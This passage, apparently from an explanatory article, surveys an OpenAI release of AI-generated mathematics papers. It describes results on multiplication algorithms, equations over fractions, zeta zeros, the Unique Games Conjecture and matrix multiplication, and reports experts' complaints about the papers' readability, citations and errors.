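The broader claim is wrong, because the release includes some of the best-known problems in mathematics and computer science. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes new algorithms for multiplying whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Multiplying two numbers of a million digits by the school method takes about a trillion steps. The best earlier algorithms take a number of steps proportional to n log n for n-digit numbers, which is in the tens of millions for a million digits. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that no algorithm could do better, but the new ones take very slightly fewer steps. The gain is far too small to speed up a computer, but anyone who has learned long multiplication can understand the question.

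Another paper in the release concerns equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. As Leech and colleagues explain, it had remained unknown whether an algorithm could do this for solutions in fractions, and OpenAI's model proved that none can.

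The release also contains a major result about prime numbers. The points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero determine how regularly the primes are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis places all the relevant zeros on a single line, and OpenAI's model proved that they lie in a band around it. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich, mathematics chair at Rutgers University, said of one of OpenAI's proofs that a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

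Verhoeff's own remark is more defensible, because he was describing the list as a whole. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the 372 solved problems in an AI-made ranking of the 500 most important open ones, which leaves about three-quarters outside it. Many of the papers have titles such as "Fontaine-Mazur modularity at the prime 2". Lehmer's problem, with its row of dancers, is much easier to explain, but it isn't famous either, and Verhoeff himself coined the name "Lehmer's permutation conjecture".

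#### Are the papers hard to read?

Verhoeff's second-hand complaint about the writing has strong support from the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, whose messages her husband, Aaronson, quotes on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. She had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that fast algorithms cannot achieve even slightly better approximations for many optimisation problems. OpenAI's model proved it, but Moshkovitz found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with citations that were often irrelevant. To find out what one part of the construction achieved, she had to ask an AI model, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

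She also wrote that the proof introduces a completely new and bizarre code, which she called "alien craziness". If other experts agree, the code would be a better counterexample to Portegies's remark about new frameworks than the hypercubes.

OpenAI seems to accept part of the criticism. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better citations, explanations and presentation in future releases. Verhoeff's article shows what such work can achieve, with small examples to introduce its ideas and a list of what it took from earlier authors. This required further work after Opus 5.5 had found the proof, and nobody could give 722 papers the same attention in a few weeks.

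Some of OpenAI's papers also contained the kind of mistake Portegies had warned about. By 8 October OpenAI had removed three of them over a sign error, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report by The Verge. Two days later Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Lammers told HOP that his doctoral students had looked forward to working on hard problems for years, but now have to check OpenAI's solutions.

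#### What use is a mountain of results?

Part of the answer is that the results support one another. The proof about equations in fractions relies on two other papers from the release, including the one on Fontaine-Mazur modularity. A paper whose title means nothing to most mathematicians can therefore be a necessary step towards a theorem that many of them know. Four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function, and at least one later preprint builds on it.

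Another example is the multiplication of matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices. In the late 1960s Strassen showed that about n^2.81 are enough. The October release lowered the exponent to 9/4, which reduces the count for tables with 10,000 rows from about a trillion to about a billion, ignoring constant factors. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no algorithm can achieve a lower exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, calls this the answer to a central mystery of algorithms, half of which was already in the October release.
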